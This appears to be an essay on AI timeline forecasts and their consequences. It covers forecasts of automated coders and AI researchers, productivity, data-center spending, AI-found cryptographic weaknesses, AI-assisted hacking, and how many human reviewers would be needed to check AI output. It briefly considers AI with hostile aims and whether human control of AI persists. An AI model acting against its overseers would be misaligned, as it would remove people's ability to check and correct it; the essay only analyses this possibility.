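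In the group's full model, uplift grows faster as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and AI also accelerates the research that produces the next models. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

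Each forecaster then adjusted the result. Eli Lifland pushed his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had done the same with an earlier model and was glad of it. He and Kokotajlo have both moved their dates a long way this year:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast yet |
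| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast yet |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

These dates are medians. Each forecaster thinks an Automated Coder is as likely as not to have arrived by then, provided that nothing except technology limits progress. The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

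The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains the move in April. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the group expected, and Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Amodei's predicted dates, meanwhile, had moved later, and by summer his forecasts and the group's were much closer than in 2025.

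### How closely events follow AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled *AI 2027* with specific predictions partly so they could grade themselves. For each measure, they compare how fast it has changed with how fast it changes in the scenario. If a benchmark score took 16 months to make a gain that takes 12 months in the scenario, its pace would be 75% of the scenario's.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. Their August update gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

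The average combines very different results. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by roughly six months, but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026. The worst numerical miss was on a survey of how much the public thinks about AI, which has little to do with how fast AI improves. The speed-up of AI research was also far behind schedule, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. That miss does more damage to Amodei's argument that AI will help build its successors than the average suggests.

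Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for the events in *AI 2027*, but their medians were somewhat later. They therefore expected progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

### The revision in November

METR's report on Anthropic reversed the finding about research speed. Five days after it appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *AI 2027*, AI research reaches that speed-up five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%.

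The forecasters now focus on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

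| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much Claude automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

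The last method simulates thousands of possible futures and keeps only those in which AI research is now going about 1.7 times as fast. In those futures, AI tends to be very good at choosing experiments already, which is why the date is so early. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up would have grown more slowly since then than in most of those futures.

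These methods are less independent than they look. The forecasters say METR's report influenced their new dates the most. The second method relies on employees' impressions, and the third relies on Claude models' ratings of Claude's work. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Comparing the two updates suggests that the August estimate of uplift was much too low. To go from 2 to 10 in three months, uplift's excess over 1 would have had to double more than three times, or about once a month. Nobody had measured growth that fast. More likely, AI was already helping a great deal in August, or 10 is too high. If uplift really was 10 in November, the simple formula, with the same five-month doubling time, gives an Automated Coder by about April 2027.

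Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, and people at the labs had been warning about short timelines for months. A forecaster could reasonably have discounted those warnings, since the labs benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. METR's report was more credible because an outside group had seen the data.

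The new dates fall around Greenblatt's deadline. If AI research became fully automated in September 2027, Anthropic's forecast would have missed that deadline by two months but still have been far closer than a forecast of 2035.

### What other AI leaders have predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The three leaders' forecasts differ in date and in how firmly they were stated, as do those of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

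| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | The same, by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably before January 2029 | Open |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI research by March 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By April 2025 | AGI within five years | Open |
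| Hassabis | January 2026 | A 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Open |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI in about ten years | Open |

Musk posted the first of his forecasts on X and gave the second at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He in effect conceded that the first had failed by repeating it for a later year. "Smarter than any single human" is also nearly impossible to score when AI abilities are so uneven.

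OpenAI's date is easier to test because it concerns one kind of work. It is about a year later than Anthropic's and close to Greenblatt's first criterion. OpenAI presented it as an internal goal, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. Greenblatt found it unclear how much of a prediction it was. The AI Futures Project now expects automated research sooner than OpenAI planned.

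Hassabis's forecast of an even chance by 2030 is compatible with most of the others, since it allows for arrival in either 2027 or 2040. He also sets a high standard, requiring a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. A lab could automate its own research well before it built such a system.

Karpathy's view differs most from Amodei's. He told Patel in October 2025 that agents were impressive but still lacked several abilities of a human employee, including reliable computer use and continual learning. He expected fixing these gaps to take about a decade. Amodei doubted that powerful AI needed continual learning.

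## What would follow if the forecast were wholly or partly right

Amodei expects powerful AI to cure most diseases, take over much office work and threaten national security. If the rival view is right, AI would run in millions of copies, but people would still have to coordinate and check them, so science and the economy would change more slowly. Some dangers would be much the same, because a criminal may need AI to be good at only one thing.

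### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimated that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR, and he thinks AI could produce them at least ten times as often.

Amodei argues that a shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He believes that hundreds of similar connections have yet to be made. This argument may seem stronger in hindsight than it is, since bacteria have many other odd features, and nobody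 can tell in advance which will turn out to be useful.

If Dario Amodei is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infections within a decade of powerful AI arriving. He also thinks it might cut cancer by 95% or more and double the human lifespan.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence. Once AI makes intelligence plentiful, he argues, the speed of progress depends on other factors, and he names five: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

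A discovery that required ten experiments in a row, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory, would take 40 weeks. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would still need just over 20, because the laboratory work would take as long as before (an example of Amdahl's law). Most of Amodei's tenfold gain therefore has to come from something other than faster thinking. A better researcher might need only four experiments, which would take about eight weeks at that speed. AI could also run many projects at once, although this would require building more laboratories.

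Even very large gains in ability can bring only small improvements when a problem is complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the measurements 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings.

Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. Better drugs would have faster trials, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

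People also have to adopt what AI invents. Amodei told Patel that large companies were adopting Anthropic's coding agent unusually quickly, but still had to complete legal reviews and security checks and explain the tool to managers two levels down. He expects powerful AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

All these limits should be strongest at the start. Amodei expects AI to find ways around them, for example by developing cell models good enough to replace some animal experiments. He thinks superior intelligence would add more than a little but would not transform the world in days.

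### Would AI stop near the best humans?

Some readers of the 2024 essay thought its predictions were too cautious. Amodei describes five to ten years in which AI is faster and more numerous than the best human experts, but not radically smarter. These critics saw no reason for progress to stop there, since an AI that could outdo every human researcher might soon design a much better AI, along with better chips to run it and robots to do its experiments.

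Amodei had written in a footnote that powerful AI would probably build more powerful AI, but that the effect on science would be smaller than people imagine because experiments and other limits would hold it back. The critics answered that AI would also put more thought into removing those limits than humanity has ever put into any subject. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to intelligence fall at that level, so neither side can settle the point. In another footnote, Amodei wrote that the pace he forecast was probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turmoil. Even if that is a good reason to slow down, it doesn't show that progress will be slow.

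Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about the limit on data. Today's models might need millions of recorded examples of each job to learn it, and collecting those for every job could take decades. The paper argues that AI could first become superhuman at AI research, then invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, which companies could gather in months. Such learning is possible, since people do it, but AI would first have to be excellent at research, including the parts that nobody can score.

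### A country of 50 million

In January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. They would take ten actions in the time anyone else took one. He suggested a national security adviser should worry that the country might have hostile aims of its own. Even if it simply followed orders, terrorists could use it to cause destruction, or a dictator could use it to seize power. Amodei thought a competent official would call it perhaps the worst security threat in a century or more.

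The comparison with fifty million people is too reassuring in one respect, because copies of a single model could all share the same fault. People disagree with each other, and in a group that large some would refuse to join a plot or would report it.

A peaceful "country of geniuses" could still take people's jobs. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported that Amodei made a much broader prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that half of all white-collar jobs would be lost within five years.

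Earlier machines took over particular skills, and displaced workers moved to other jobs. When farms needed fewer people, for instance, former farm workers found jobs in factories. Amodei doubts that this will happen again, because AI could do the new jobs too.

Gaps in AI's abilities would change the effect on jobs. Amodei gives the example of a machine that makes widgets but needs a person to load the raw material. If loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, each worker can make 100 times as many, and may be worth more than before. In 2024 he found this reassuring, and wrote that as long as AI was better at only 90% of a job, people would become more productive at the other 10% and earn more. By 2026 he was stressing that AI companies look for such gaps and train their next models to close them, often within months. His forecast for jobs therefore depends on how long the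 gaps last, as does the rest of the dispute.

### How many people would have to check the work

If the weak spots do last, people have to review what the copies produce. Take a million copies working at ten times human speed. Every hour, they do ten million hours' worth of human work. If reviewers receive it in pieces that would each take a person 16 hours, 625,000 pieces arrive every hour. At 10 minutes per piece, about 104,000 reviewers must be on duty at all times. In general,

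reviewers on duty = N × s × r / L

Here N is the number of copies, s is their speed compared with a person's, r is the review time in hours, and L is the length of each piece in hours of human work.

The copies work day and night, so staffing each reviewing post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The table does not include cover for holidays.

| Review time per 16-hour piece | Reviewers on duty | Full-time reviewers employed |
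|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10,400 | 44,000 |
| 10 minutes | 104,000 | 438,000 |
| 1 hour | 625,000 | 2.6 million |
| 4 hours | 2.5 million | 10.5 million |

By the same calculation, the copies do the work of 42 million full-time employees. If each review takes 10 minutes, one reviewer covers the work of 96 employees. A large country could probably find 438,000 people to review ordinary office work, but probably not 438,000 specialists to review work that only specialists can judge.

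Suppose only 10,000 qualified reviewers are on duty. At 10 minutes per piece, they can review 960,000 hours' worth of work each hour, which is enough to keep 96,000 copies busy. The other 904,000 copies would add nothing to output, and neither would more copies or faster ones. Output would double if reviews took half as long, or if each piece were twice as long but took no longer to review.

Review also causes delay when each piece of work depends on the one before, and it takes up a larger share of the time as the copies get faster. At ten times human speed, a copy finishes a 16-hour piece in 96 minutes, so a 10-minute review adds about a tenth to the time. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the piece takes less than 10 minutes, so the copy would spend about half its time waiting for approval, even if a reviewer were always ready.

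Ten minutes may also be optimistic. When programmers in the eye-tracking experiment found a planted defect, they had taken nearly 11 minutes on average, and the programs were much shorter than two days' work. On METR's fitted curve, the early Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at about 52% of 16-hour software tasks. At that rate, reviewers would have to reject almost half the work, so each accepted piece would need almost two reviews, or about 19 minutes at ten minutes per review. The example also leaves out the people who choose the goals and fit the pieces together.

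### A smaller office

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has described what a small office might look like in this world. The council had a staff of about 35 under him. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work.

Furman had also worked there as a junior in the 1990s, writing short analyses and memos. He believes AI, directed by his old bosses, could do 95% of that job. The remaining 5% included finding a clean tie for the economist Joseph Stiglitz after a spill. AI could not do the chair's job, which consists mostly of briefing the President, testifying to Congress and persuading people in meetings.

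Intelligence and seniority have little to do with whose job is safe. Furman thinks some senior economists at the CEA are more at risk than junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, who spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. Nobody has tried running the CEA with ten people, and his suggestion annoyed many former colleagues. But he knows both jobs well, and his division of the work fits the rival view closely. His suggestion still implies that about 25 of the 35 jobs would disappear, unless the CEA took on more work.

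Furman learned from doing the junior job before he had the senior one. If offices stop hiring people to write first drafts, in 15 years they may have trouble finding anyone who can tell whether the AI's draft is any good.

### The data center bet

Anthropic must order computing power one to two years before it needs it, so Amodei has to commit the company's money based on his expectations. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, he told Patel, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion a year of computing.

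If revenue grew only fivefold a year, Anthropic would have $250 billion to pay that bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, it would have $100 billion. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion. He therefore buys less and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away.

Patel found this hard to reconcile with the forecast. He argued that a country of real geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, and that if existing drug companies did not want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own. Amodei replied that he was more confident about the technology than about sales. He said the first trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the country of geniuses, or conceivably five, but he found it hard to imagine that the industry would not reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

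The explanation is reasonable, but besides slow sales, he also pointed out that a buyer would go bankrupt if the geniuses themselves arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. A company can sensibly act on a hunch with even odds, but it shouldn't bet its survival on a particular year.

Other companies planned to invest more than Anthropic. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Anthropic planned to spend $50 billion on US data centers, while Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 alone and Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $185 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have large businesses outside AI that could support them through a bad year or two.

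### The economy in late 2026

So far, AI has affected the US economy mainly through this spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without it, and found that data centers alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

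These estimates leave out gains in productivity (output per hour of work). Furman believes AI has begun to raise it slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve had reached a similar view using evidence up to June. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found small and mixed effects on jobs, and noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly before current AI tools could have caused the rise.

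*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) quotes Furman's prediction that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, that would make an hour of work 28% more productive instead of 16%. Amodei suggested to Patel that the whole economy might grow by 10–20% a year, and even 10% would make it 2.6 times as large after ten years. Furman guessed that only about a tenth of firms had worked out how to gain much from AI. Some of the others had become less productive for now because they were paying staff to experiment.

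Amodei agrees that the country of geniuses does not exist yet, so none of this refutes him. It does show that a run of famous proofs, or a 45-fold rise in code at one company, is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. A harder test would come after a lab had built a system that met his definition. If productivity were still growing at 2.5% a year five years later, he would have been badly wrong about how fast such a system spreads.

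### When one strong field is enough

Some dangers do not depend on businesses changing first. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

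Code-breaking is close to mathematics, where AI was already strongest. A model that could break codes might still draw cluttered charts or lose track of a rope in a photograph, but it would be just as dangerous. Having a human in the loop would offer no protection if that human were the attacker. A thief would choose the target, supply the context and sell the stolen data, and could easily check the model's work because a method that breaks a code produces readable text.

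The autumn's cyberattacks required much less ability. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. The agency found no new methods, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's count does not separate them from the rest.

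An attacker can also tolerate errors that would ruin an office. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 100,000 attempts produce 100 break-ins, and nobody has to review the failures, which do the attacker almost no harm.

Defenders can use the same models, and the British agency believed that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. But to be protected, thousands of organisations have to install updates or replace their cryptography, which involves all the meetings and approvals that Amodei described to Patel. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses first, did not plan to finish switching to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Slow adoption gives workers and institutions time to adjust to AI, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit weaknesses that have not yet been fixed.

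### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that acts for itself. They expect AI's abilities to reach the economy slowly, through products, habits and institutions, while people stay in charge and controlling AI becomes a growing part of their jobs.

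The staffing example supports part of this. With 10-minute reviews, checking takes only about 1% as much human labour as doing the work by hand, so a firm would save little by dropping it, and control could easily survive as a human job. But it would employ only 438,000 reviewers, while the copies would be doing the work of 42 million people. For all 42 million to have reviewing jobs, the copies would have to do 96 times as much work. Control could therefore make up most of the remaining office work and still employ few people, unless reviews take much longer or demand grows enormously.

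theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, the writer argues, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. Companies could close each remaining gap by paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings.

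This is a serious challenge to any list of things that AI supposedly can't learn. But recordings show what people do better than they show why, and the conclusion about jobs isn't true by definition. People might keep the job of authorising an AI's actions because they didn't trust it to behave well, however able it was. Amodei expects human work to make sense for a while after powerful AI arrives, because AI might still be expensive for some tasks.

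In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless something breaks the usual pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was not yet the break he had in mind, because people still directed the research, but it makes his exception more important than it was in July.

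Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest statement of the view on 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than technical progress does. They announced a research group to study those limits, and they want society to become more resilient rather than rely mainly on making AI models safe. This autumn's attacks are a good argument for that priority, because ordinary precautions would mostly have stopped them.

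Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's 2024 essay as an example of technological determinism, which they describe as the belief that superintelligence will overcome such limits. That is a little unfair, because Amodei spends pages on experiments, laws and habits. He and his critics agree that these limits exist, but he thinks AI will get round most of them within ten years, while they think people and organisations will keep setting the pace for much longer.

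They also disagree about how much choice people have. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much research aims at replacing workers, and that developers could build more systems that help people work together. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects even the word "normal", treating the label as a rhetorical choice. The word can mean that a technology spreads as slowly as electricity did, or that a school or an office has to accept it. These meanings are easy to confuse, but the first can be true without the second.
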